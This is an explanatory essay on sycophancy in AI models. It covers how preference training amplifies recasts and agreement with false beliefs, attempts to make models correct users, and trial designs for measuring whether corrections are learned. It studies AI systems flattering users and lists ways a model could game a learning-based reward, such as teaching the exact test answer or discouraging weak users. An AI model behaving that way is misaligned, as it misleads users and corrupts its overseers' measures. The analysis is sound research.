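An assistant that can correctly state when a tax payment is due may still write the flattering reply about the extension. One reason is that companies train assistants partly on what people prefer. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores a reply by predicting how much people will like it. It then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

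### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters see the question from the Python beginner who thinks that lists can't be changed, with two replies:

- Recast: "Great question! Start with `items = ["milk"]` and then use `items.append("eggs")`."
- Plain correction: "That's not right about lists. You can change one after you make it, so `items.append("eggs")` adds eggs to the list you already have."

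The code works in both the recast and the plain correction. Many raters will therefore choose by tone, and the recast is shorter and friendlier. A rater who shares the beginner's mistaken belief may think the plain correction is wrong. The recast teaches less, but raters can't see that, because the beginner's next mistake comes long after the comparison.

Say that 60% of raters choose the recast. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two replies, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into the chance that raters prefer the first:

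*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

For a 60% chance that a rater prefers the recast, the recast has to score about 0.41 higher than the plain correction. In a simplified account of tuning, the company multiplies the assistant's chance of writing each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* is how hard the company tunes, then rescales the chances to add up to 1. If the assistant wrote each reply half the time before tuning, it writes the recast 60% of the time when *β* is 1. When *β* is 5, it writes the recast 88% of the time and the plain correction only 12% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the plain correction.

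Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process for replies that agree with a false belief in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They prove that light tuning makes such replies more common if they score higher on average than replies that correct the belief. The bias comes from the raters' choices, and tuning amplifies it.

The average score depends on how strongly raters prefer a reply as well as how often it wins. Suppose the assistant words its correction in ten ways, equally often. Nine of them lose narrowly to the recast, with 45% of the votes, but the tenth is so clear that 95% of raters prefer it. The corrections' average score is still higher than the recast's, so tuning makes corrections more common. A company could therefore gain a lot by including a few excellent corrections among the replies that raters compare.

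Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

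The reward models favoured the correction on most questions, so preference training doesn't always work against it. But the alternative in this test was open agreement. The researchers didn't score any recasts, which are probably harder to mark down because they contain the right answer.

### What people prefer

Several experiments have found that people like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more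 likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy above agreement, one to be more flattering, and one to be less flattering, and gave the fourth no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect (3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the most flattering one). They were also less satisfied with it than with the version without special instructions (3.76 against 4.41).

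These topics had no right answer, so the participants weren't reacting to corrections of fact. The instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked. A more worrying result is that people lost confidence in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% for the version without special instructions. A good correction should make people less confident in a false belief, but a company that tunes its model for user satisfaction may train this effect away.

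Models still have some room to speak plainly. Neither flattering version got significantly better ratings than the version without special instructions. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose as the replies became neutral or affirming, then fell when they became sycophantic, and the most flattering replies didn't seem warmer. People may dislike a harsh reply more than they enjoy flattery. If so, a courteous correction need not lower approval much.

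### Written instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to do. Companies give their models general rules of this kind. OpenAI writes in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, but it should generally avoid being deliberately vague.

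A model that followed these rules wouldn't confirm a false belief, but it could still send a recast. For example, it could reply with two lines of working Python code, which contain no flattery and nothing false or vague. To rule out recasts when a novice needs a correction, a company would have to add a rule that users should be able to tell what they got wrong.

Designers of a particular product can be more specific. *Practicing a Second Language Without Fear* includes the full instructions for its mixed-reality characters. These told the characters to correct errors "when appropriate", be supportive, and use the most appropriate of four strategies: recast, repetition, explicit correction and clarification request. Each strategy came with an example, such as "No, you should say went, not goed" for explicit correction. But the only advice on choosing was to vary the strategies so that the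 corrections sounded natural. The instructions didn't tie the choice to what the learner knew or how much the error mattered. They also limited replies to 175 characters, which left little room to explain a correction.

Twenty-one learners tried the system. They valued the corrections, and one said they felt neither embarrassed nor angry. But beginners and intermediate learners sometimes noticed a correction only several turns later, or when a character corrected them explicitly or asked what they meant. One couldn't remember a mistake because the characters "asked me something else immediately". Six language-teaching experts reviewed recordings of the sessions and found the corrections inconsistent.

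A better instruction would name the conditions for a correction and the parts it needs. For a general assistant, it might read:

> If the user says something false that could affect what they do next, say so at the start, in words close to theirs. Give the right version and one short reason. Don't praise the false claim, and don't hedge unless you're unsure. If what the user said is true, don't correct it.

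Nobody has tested this wording, but similar instructions can make a model much firmer. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time at the end, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. On questions without this pressure, the two versions scored about the same (53.0% and 54.3%), so the instruction helped the model keep its correct answers without adding to its knowledge.

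Instructions are less effective at producing a particular form of correction. Sumner and Dillon told GPT-4o to fix only clear errors, but it went back to rewriting whole sentences. An experiment with recasts showed that a smaller model may misunderstand the name of a technique altogether.

### Starting the reply with "Wait a minute"

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so a developer can steer the reply by writing its first few words. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky proposed starting with "Wait a minute". The model then probably continues with a doubt or correction, because these often follow that phrase in ordinary writing.

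*Pushback in a Haystack* tested this in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers had noticed that the two Qwen models, which pushed back most consistently, used the word "wait" in more than 95% of their written reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 2.7%. For each model and language, they took 500 of the requests from the student and the professor and started the reply with "Wait a minute", in English or in the user's language.

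Both versions could make models push back more often against false statements. They could also reduce praise, confirmation and hedging, though they didn't always remove them. But some of the additional objections were to true statements.

Even a small increase in false objections would matter, because users make many more true statements than false ones. A safer design would use the phrase only in the model's hidden reasoning, as a signal to check the claim, and base the reply on the result of the check. Some developers also cannot use the method, because not every commercial service lets customers write the start of a reply.

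### A new word for recasting

*Concept Tokens* changes a small part of the model itself. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The researchers added a new token to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. GPT-5 wrote eight definitions of recasting, and the researchers replaced all 64 occurrences of the word "recasting" with the new token. They then adjusted only the new token's numbers so that the model predicted the definitions as well as possible. They didn't train it on any sample conversations.

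The model then played an English tutor for beginners, responding to 306 short answers taken from the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren aged 9 to 11, who had described a picture of a girl on a bicycle. It was supposed to recast any errors and ask a follow-up question. The researchers compared five instructions and classified the replies by hand. The first three columns of results cover the 215 answers with errors, and the last covers the 91 without.

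| Instruction to the tutor | Recast | Explicit correction | No correction | "Corrected" an answer that was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about correcting | 23% | 24% | 53% | 8% |
| Use the technique named by the new token | 62% | 26% | 12% | 54% |
| Avoid the technique named by the new token | 20% | 8% | 72% | 2% |
| Use "recasting" | 17% | 78% | 5% | 70% |
| Use "recasting", with all eight definitions | 94% | 6% | under 1% | 90% |

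When the instruction used the ordinary word "recasting", the model mostly gave explicit corrections instead of recasts. Adding the definitions fixed this but made the model recast nearly everything. When a child correctly wrote "she's 14 years old", it replied "She's fourteen years old" without asking a question. With the definitions, only 63% of its replies included a follow-up question, compared with 98% with the new token.

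The token made recasts much more common, but telling the model to avoid recasts hardly reduced them (from 23% to 20%). Explicit correction fell instead, from 24% to 8%. The token seems to have partly controlled how often the model corrected errors at all. A designer who told this model to avoid recasts, hoping for plain corrections, would mostly get no correction. A token for explicit correction might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

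Every instruction that made the model correct more errors also made it "correct" more answers that were right. Newer and larger models may be better at telling errors from right answers, but anyone who trains a model to correct should test it on people who haven't made a mistake.

### Tuning on examples and rewards

The most expensive methods retrain much more of the model. A company can train it on examples of good corrections, or on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The company can choose the better reply by a standard other than what people like, so training on pairs doesn't have to lead to flattery.

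*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give replies that make a student's next answer more likely to be right. The researchers collected several possible replies at each point in tutoring conversations, from human tutors and various models, and paired good replies with poor ones. They then tuned the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. The tuned tutor was significantly better than the untuned model at leading students to correct answers, and the quality of its teaching was comparable to that of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

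The students in this study were simulated, and a right answer in the next turn shows repair but not lasting learning. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) instead trains on whole conversations, in which one model plays the student and another guides it to the answer to a problem with a single numerical solution. A hint that helps only three turns later can therefore still count in the tutor's favour. *PEARL* (2026), a tutor that guides students step by step, learned from a reward that combined teaching quality with factual correctness. It performed about as well as leading commercial models and open systems built for tutoring.

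These tutors are a useful model for an assistant whose user wants to learn, but developers can't copy their rewards without changes. A tutor that learns to hold back the answer would be dangerous for someone about to take both paracetamol and acetaminophen, which are the same drug. Simulated students also don't get annoyed or close the window, as novices might, and the model playing the student may already know the answer, so it can respond to hints that would baffle a beginner.

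Another option is to keep the usual reward but subtract a penalty for agreeing with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops tuning from making agreement more common. In the Python example, the smallest penalty on recasts would be 0.41, the same as the recast's lead, and the assistant would keep writing each reply half the time. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

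The penalty depends on a program that can detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell a neutral reply from a mild endorsement. A model can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Recasts would probably avoid the penalty, since they don't agree with anything. For novices, it would be better to penalize any reply that doesn't explicitly correct a harmful false claim.

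It also matters who rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues suspect that reward models learn more sycophancy when the person who wrote a message also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the message. The thumbs-up button in a chat window collects ratings this way, and a novice who was wrong about lists and got a friendly recast has good reason to press it. Raters who know the subject and didn't write the question are a better source of ratings, especially if the company asks them, "Would this user now know that lists can be changed?" instead of "Which reply do you prefer?"

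### Rewarding what the user can do later

A company could also leave approval out and reward the assistant for what users can do afterwards. Suppose it invites some beginners to do a related task a week later, without help. The reward for each conversation could be

*R* = *S* − *E* − 4*W*

*S* is 1 if the person succeeds at the task and 0 if they don't. *E* is the share of similar people who succeed without talking to the assistant. *W* is 1 if the assistant rejected something true and 0 otherwise. The 4 makes the penalty for a wrong correction four times the reward for a success, and a company could choose another number.

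If 30% of beginners can do the task anyway, the reward is 0.7 for a success and −0.3 for a failure. A recast that everyone likes but nobody learns from gets an average reward of zero. A plain correction that raises the success rate to 60% gets an average of 0.3, even if people rate it lower.

A model trained on this reward would find ways to earn it without teaching well:

- It could teach the exact answer to the later task. The company should keep the task out of the training conversations and change it often.
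- It could discourage weaker users so that only strong ones come back for the test. Counting everyone invited, and treating those who don't return as failures, removes most of the benefit.
- It could object to almost everything if the company tested only people with false beliefs. The sample needs plenty of people who were right, or *W* will almost always be 0.
- It could give long lessons to people who only wanted a working script. For them, the company should measure whether the script worked and whether a false belief caused any harm.
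- If simulated students took the test, it could learn phrases that make them answer correctly but mean nothing to a person.

Tests with real people are also slow and costly, and no company could run one for every reply. It is more practical to train on expert raters' judgements and run the delayed test on a small sample of conversations. If replies that the raters thought clear don't help users later, the company should change what it asks the raters before it tunes the model further.

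## Measuring whether a correction was taken up

A Python beginner who reads "You can change a list after you make it" and answers "Thanks!" may have understood the correction, skipped over it or not believed it. To find out which, an evaluator has to ask the beginner to do something with it. The table gives five levels, from noticing the correction to using it in a new context, with a test for each.

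| Level | Test | How a beginner can pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the correction | "Did the assistant disagree with anything you wrote? If so, what?" | They saw the disagreement but didn't believe it |
| Can restate it | "What would you tell a friend who thinks lists can't be changed?" | They repeat the assistant's sentence |
| Repaired the error | They fix their own program, which builds a new list for every item | They paste in the assistant's line |
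| Still has it a week later | Without the assistant: "After `items = ["milk"]` and `items.append("eggs")`, what does `print(items)` show?" | They remember this one example |
| Applies it to a new case | "After `items = ["milk", "eggs"]` and `items.sort()`, what does `print(items)` show?" | They guess, or they think everything in Python can be changed |

To check whether a beginner has learned that lists can be changed, an assistant can ask what order a list containing "milk" and then "eggs" will be in after `sort`. A beginner who still thinks lists are fixed will expect "milk" to stay first. The question works best alongside one about something that can't be changed, such as a piece of text. After `name = "anna"` and `name.upper()`, printing `name` still gives "anna". A beginner who answers the list question correctly but expects "ANNA" has applied the correction too broadly.

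### Thanks, echoes and repair

An acknowledgement such as "thanks" politely closes the exchange and shows, at most, that the user read some of the reply. Users seldom write one. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) reports that in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, 2.1% of users who replied acknowledged the assistant's message when it had clearly challenged something they said, compared with 5.5% when it had agreed with them. An evaluator who counts thanks will therefore tend to favour assistants that agree.

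*Assessing the effectiveness of interactional feedback for L2 acquisition* (Nassaji, 2020) reviews the ways researchers have tried to tell whether correction in conversation works, and treats the choice of measure as an unsolved problem. Drawing on this article, Šekrst and Kovačić warn that a learner who repairs an error straight away may have noticed the correction in some way, but may also be repeating it mechanically. A novice who pastes in the assistant's code is like a pupil repeating a recast, and because the program works, the pasting looks like repair.

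The same problem turns up in programming courses. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 pieces of code submitted by students at the University of California, Berkeley, and an AI tutor's comments on them. A language model judged whether each sentence of a comment had influenced the student's next version of the code and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. The course used two versions of the tutor in different years. When a comment gave away the answer, students correctly applied 68% of the feedback they used from one tutor and 79% from the other, compared with 51% and 53% when it didn't. The researchers suspect that students were copying the answers.

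Copying can also make a whole class look better than it is. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' results on mathematics problems before and after ChatGPT's release. On word problems, which students can easily hand to an AI, scores seemed to rise without supervision and fell in supervised tests. Other things also changed over those years, but an evaluator with only the unsupervised scores would have seen progress.

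To rule out copying, the evaluator can ask the beginner to fix an error that the assistant's line of code wouldn't fix. For example, if the assistant showed how to add eggs to a list, the evaluator can ask the beginner to fix code that removes an item.

Asking readers to restate a correction can also show whether they missed it. *Pushback in a Haystack* could have separated readers who missed a correction from those who rejected it by asking, "What did the assistant say about this?" and "Do you think it's right?" Someone who missed the correction needs a clearer one, while someone who rejected it needs a better reason to accept it.

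### Trials that tested people without the AI

Several recent trials of AI tutors tested what people could do once they no longer had the AI. None compared recasts with explicit corrections, but they show which parts of a test matter.

The largest study, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 2,383 adults to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with an expert human tutor, or an hour of unrelated educational videos. The subject was the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. Everyone took one 27-question test before the hour and another afterwards. Former exam writers wrote new questions for both tests, since existing ones might have been in a model's training data. The researchers also randomized which test each participant took first, so that a difference in difficulty couldn't look like learning.

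AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two extra correct answers. The AI and human tutors' results differed by only 0.6 points and were statistically equivalent. People could use what they had learned on new questions right after the lesson, but the trial had no later test to show whether this lasted. It also had no group that practised alone, so some of the gain may have come from the practice rather than the tutor.

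*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a smaller trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Some got fixed, prewritten hints, and others got tutoring from a person or from Google's LearnLM model under human supervision. The pupils tutored by LearnLM transferred their knowledge better than those with human tutors alone. The researchers call the trial exploratory.

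A trial on misconceptions comes closer to correcting a novice, and it shows how much the timing of the test can matter. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), participants had an AI conversation aimed at their misconception, had a neutral AI conversation or read a textbook passage. Ten days later, the group whose conversation targeted the misconception believed it least, followed by the textbook readers. After two months, that group's belief was still about 20 points below that of the neutral-conversation group, but its lead over the textbook readers had shrunk to 8 points and was no longer significant.

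Testing people on new cases can produce a different result from testing them on old ones. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), people judged news items, discussed them with an AI that presented evidence, and later judged new items without it. The AI improved their judgements by 21% while they were using it, but their performance on new items without it fell by 15.3%. The conversations corrected beliefs about particular stories but didn't teach people to spot other false ones. A new Python case should be closer to the old one, because the rule about lists is meant to cover both.

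Language researchers also have reason to delay testing. According to the review *Interaction and instructed second language acquisition*, the benefits of conversation for learners showed more clearly on delayed posttests. In the New Zealand classes, the lasting advantage of corrections like "You need past tense" appeared only on the test 12 days later.

### Designing an evaluation

A company that wants to know how its assistant should correct Python beginners can compare a recast, a prompt, an explicit correction and no correction on the following timetable.

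| When | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Judge 12 statements about Python, half of them true, and say how sure they are |
| Day 4 | Ask the assistant for help with a program and get the kind of reply their group was assigned |
| Straight afterwards | Half of each group repair a program, restate the correction and say what they noticed |
| Days 11 to 14 | Answer old and new questions without the assistant |
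| After two months | Answer another set |

#### Planted errors or natural ones

The company can give participants a message containing a planted false claim, or it can find people who already believe something false. Planting gives everyone the same error and makes noticing easy to measure. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment that planted errors in the AI's replies instead, with 360 errors in 540 replies. The researchers checked whether participants' written requests described the error, and later asked participants whether they had noticed that specific problem, suspected something without identifying it, or noticed nothing. The middle answer is worth keeping because it separates people who thought "something about lists seemed off" from people who noticed nothing.

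Correcting a false belief that participants were given five minutes earlier doesn't test whether they would give up an established one. Errors participants already hold are better for testing whether a correction lasts, and the pretest can find them. It should be given a few days before the conversation and mix the false claim about lists with unrelated statements, so that participants don't guess what the study is about.

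#### Assigning the replies

A computer then randomly assigns everyone who believes the false claim to one of four groups. They ask the same question about adding an item to a shopping list, and the replies differ only in how they correct the belief:

- Recast: the assistant gives the `append` code without comment.
- Prompt: it says there's a mistake in the message, suggests changing the first item of a list and asks what the beginner sees.
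- Explicit correction: it says that lists can be changed, gives the `append` code and adds a short reason.
- No correction: it gives `items = items + ["eggs"]`, which works by building a new list and so fits the false belief.

The replies should be similar in length and tone, or the company won't know whether people responded to the correction or to a friendlier message. The assistant must also keep to its assigned form if the conversation continues. If it gives the answer after a beginner ignores the prompt, that person has received an explicit correction. The analysis should still count each person in the group they started in, including those who never answered the prompt, because some real users won't answer either.

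Leaving a group uncorrected is acceptable for lists but not for paracetamol. Everyone should get a full explanation after the last test.

#### Testing without teaching

Users can learn of a correction from the questions meant to measure whether they took it up. For example, someone asked "Did the assistant disagree with you?" may scroll back and find the correction for the first time. The repair task should therefore come first, then the restatement, and finally the question about noticing.

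Taking an immediate test might affect how people do on the one a week later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for testing whether people can check claims better after using AI, suggests randomly excusing some participants from the immediate test, so only half of each group take it here. If the people who skipped it do much worse on the later test, the immediate test helped the others learn.

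The same protocol suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, then testing participants on new claims that they judge without AI. Researchers should decide in advance which other resources people may use and how to treat late answers. For example, anyone who answers after day 14 could count as missing. The protocol also notes that a one-week test can't establish effects over months.

Old questions repeat the case from the conversation, and new questions apply the same rule to a different case, as with `sort`. The company should write two sets of each kind and swap them between participants, as in StudentBench.

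#### Statements that were true

Half of the pretest statements in the timetable are true, because if every test statement were false, a reply that made people doubt everything would look like a success. Participants judge the statements again at the end, and the evaluator subtracts any loss of belief in the true ones from the loss of belief in the false ones. If belief in both falls by the same amount, the assistant has only made participants more suspicious in general.

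These people were told nothing false about the true statements, so the company also has to check how often its assistant objects to correct statements. It can send the assistant several hundred true statements of the kind beginners make and have experts read the replies. This check needs no participants and should happen before the trial, because an assistant that often contradicts correct statements isn't ready to use explicit corrections.

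#### Discouragement

After the conversation, participants could have ten minutes to ask the assistant anything about another part of Python. The company can count how many questions they ask, how many people leave early, and how many do not return for the later tests.

Huang found that WildChat users left the conversation slightly more often after the assistant challenged them than after it agreed with them. Among those who replied, 20.5% disputed or rejected the assistant's message after a challenge, compared with 8.2% after agreement. These were ordinary conversations and challenges were not assigned at random, so users who were already unhappy may have received more of them. A randomised trial would avoid this problem.

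Measuring confidence requires two questions, because a good correction should make beginners less sure that lists are fixed without making them less sure that they can learn Python. *Is That Clear?* used a scale from 0 to 100 to measure how confident people were in using a reply unchanged, and a similar scale would work here.

### How many people the trial needs

The number of participants depends on how large a difference the company wants to detect. Suppose the company expects 28.7% of the recast group and 46.7% of the explicit correction group to reject the false claim afterwards, the same gap that English speakers showed between indirect pushback and explicit refutation in *Pushback in a Haystack*. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. For one yes-or-no answer per person, the number needed in each group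 is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.287 and *p*₂ = 0.467, the average *p̄* is 0.377. The top of the fraction is (1.343 + 0.566)², or 3.64, and the bottom is 0.18², or 0.0324. Dividing gives 112.5, so each group needs 113 people.

The original experiment had about 25 English speakers for each kind of reply, and each person gave five ratings, making about 125 ratings per kind. Ratings from one person tend to be similar, because someone sceptical in one rating is likely to be sceptical in the others. If the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.2 (an invented figure), the effective number of ratings is divided by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 125 ratings carry about as much information as 69 independent ones.

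Dropouts raise the required sample size again. If a quarter of each group doesn't return and the company counts them as failures, the two success rates fall to about 21.5% and 35%, and each group needs 174 people, or 696 across four groups. If only half of the volunteers believe the false claim at the start, nearly 1,400 people have to take the pretest.

To detect half the original difference, 37.7% versus 46.7%, the company would need about 470 people per group before allowing for dropouts. A trial of 174 per group can probably distinguish a good correction from a poor one, but not from another good one.

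Comparing all six pairs of the four groups makes a false positive more likely, so the company should choose one main comparison before starting. Comparing recasts with explicit correction is the natural choice, since many assistants already use recasts.

### What the results might look like

The results in this table are invented. Each group has 200 beginners who all believed at the start that lists can't be changed. People who didn't return count as wrong on both later questions.

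| Reply | Average rating (out of 5) | Working code at once | Noticed a correction | Came back | Old question right after a week | New question right after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.4 | 90% | 4% | 82% | 14% | 12% |
| Recast | 4.6 | 95% | 21% | 84% | 28% | 17% |
| Prompt | 3.5 | 58% | 66% | 66% | 42% | 35% |
| Explicit correction | 4.1 | 93% | 79% | 78% | 50% | 37% |

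A company that judged by ratings or by the number of working programs would choose the recast. But a week later, 28% of the recast group could answer the old question, compared with 50% of the explicit correction group.

Some people in the group without a correction also answered correctly, because they had learned about lists elsewhere or guessed. Compared with that group, the recast added 14 points on the old question and the explicit correction added 36. On the new question, the recast added only 5 points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. Most people who learned anything from the recast learned what `append` does, but not that lists can be changed. In the group without a correction, 4% still reported one, so a few of the people who "noticed" a correction in the other groups were probably guessing too.

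The prompt seems to have done 8 points worse than the explicit correction on the old question, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 18, so the trial can't rank them. A better explanation for the gap is that fewer people in the prompt group came back. Among those who did, 84 of 132 got the old question right in the prompt group and 100 of 156 in the explicit correction group, which is 64% in both.

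That doesn't prove that prompts teach as well, because the people who put up with a prompt may have been the most motivated. An assistant that asked the question and gave the answer in the same reply might keep more people, and the company could next test it against the explicit correction with larger groups.

### Coding conversations automatically

Trials are slow, so companies will also want to measure whether users take up corrections in ordinary conversations. This requires labeling what each user did after each correction, and there are far too many conversations to do that by hand.

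*SLA-LENS*, a system published in October 2026, measures whether learners take up corrections in language classes. Its developers applied it to 40 transcripts of online Spanish lessons, containing about 21,800 sentences. A language model, GPT-4.1, labels the purpose of each sentence, using the neighbouring sentences as context. A learner's response to feedback is labelled as successful repair, incomplete repair, acknowledgement or no uptake. In the developers' example, a learner says "Mi hermana tengo trece años" ("My sister have thirteen years"), and the teacher explains that the verb should be "tiene". The learner's "Okay" counts as acknowledgement, and the corrected sentence that follows counts as successful repair. Designers of AI assistants could similarly distinguish a user who only says "Thanks!" from one who repairs the program.

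Three experts checked the labels on one lesson of 653 sentences. The developers report F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect score is 100. GPT-4.1 scored 88 for finding teachers' feedback but only 77 for finding learners' responses to it. Responses are harder to label because the same words can serve different purposes. For instance, GPT-4.1 labelled one teacher's "muy bien" as praise when the teacher was just moving on to the first question.

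*SLA-LENS* links corrections to responses based on how close together they are in the transcript. Its developers don't treat these links as confirmed or claim that the results show learning.

Labelling mistakes can make a real difference look smaller. As an invented example, suppose a system detects 75% of repairs and reports a repair in 5% of cases where there was none. If 20% of users repair the error after a recast and 40% do after an explicit correction, the system will report 19% and 33%, so a 20-point gap will look like 14 points. The measured gap could also be too large if repairs are easier to recognise after explicit corrections than after recasts. The company should have people label a random sample from each group and correct the totals for the mistakes they find.

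Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026), in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, used software with no hand coding to study 78 university learners of German. Each learner did one spot-the-difference task with a classmate and another with an AI that spoke. The researchers counted uptake when a learner produced a word or grammatical pattern that the partner had used first. They state that this is short-term reuse, not acquisition.

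On average, learners reused 7.3 grammatical patterns from the AI and 5.4 from classmates. The AI also talked more, but learners still reused its recent patterns more often after the researchers adjusted for this. Vocabulary reuse did not differ significantly after the same adjustment.

The software also counted cases in which a learner made an error, the partner then used the correct form, and the learner later got it right. This is close to repair after a recast, but the learner doesn't have to answer straight away. There were 38 cases with classmates and 27 with the AI, too few to show a reliable difference. A company could search for the same pattern in chats with beginners, for example by checking whether someone who wrote `new_items = items.append("eggs")` later uses `append` correctly on another list.

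Among the 55 learners who filled in the surveys, those who paused less while speaking to the AI were more satisfied, but neither measure of reuse predicted satisfaction. Learners seem to have judged the conversation by how smoothly they could talk. The surveys covered one session with a small group, and the result concerns reuse rather than correction, but it is another reason not to treat a good rating as a sign of learning.

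Ratings from programming students are also a poor guide to whether a correction was taken up. Niousha and colleagues found that, other things being equal, students rated a comment as more helpful when they had used it and less helpful when it pointed out a mistake. Comments that offered guidance got higher ratings. But all the measures together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so the ratings depended mostly on other factors.

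### Measures for live conversations

Chat logs rarely contain a test, but users' next messages give some clues about whether they took up a correction. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) offers a way to sort these messages. It classifies what users did after the assistant proposed how to proceed, using about 1,800 English conversations from WildChat. One language model found the proposals and another checked them. The labels fit corrections fairly well, as these invented examples show.

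| Label | What the Python beginner might write next |
|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance | "Oh, so I can change it after all." |
| Accepts within limits | "OK, for lists, but mine has round brackets." |
| Implicit acceptance | "How do I take the milk out of `items` again?" |
| Revision | "Isn't that only true in newer versions?" |
| Rejection | "No, my teacher said they're fixed." |
| No uptake | "Now make it print the total." |

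The most useful message here is the question about taking out the milk. It doesn't mention the correction, but the beginner wouldn't ask it if they still thought lists couldn't be changed. "Now make it print the total" is the hardest to interpret, because a beginner could send it after understanding the correction at once or without ever seeing it.

Disagreement is easy to undercount. Huang used a language model to detect it in users' messages, and the model found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public set of labelled conversations. If users who disagree tend to be brief, a company that relies on automatic counts may think those users accepted its assistant's corrections.

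Simulated users may be a poor substitute for real ones in these tests, even though they answer every question and never drop out. Huang had models write the user's next message in real conversations. One GPT model pushed back equally often (27.1%) whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's claim, and it responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. Huang had 20 conversations checked in which the assistant had endorsed a false claim. In half of them, the simulated user corrected the claim it was supposed to believe, while no real user did. Two Claude models reacted to challenges more as people do, but they objected about twice as often. A simulated novice who already knows that lists can be changed will pass the delayed test whatever the assistant says.

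A better use of logs is to look for the same error again. If a beginner treats lists as fixed on Monday and does so again in another conversation two weeks later, the correction didn't last. If users have agreed to this use of their conversations, the company could randomly vary whether its assistant uses recasts or explicit corrections for harmless errors, then compare how often the errors come back. It should also compare how many people in each group returned, because someone who was put off by the correction and stopped using the assistant won't repeat the error in the logs.
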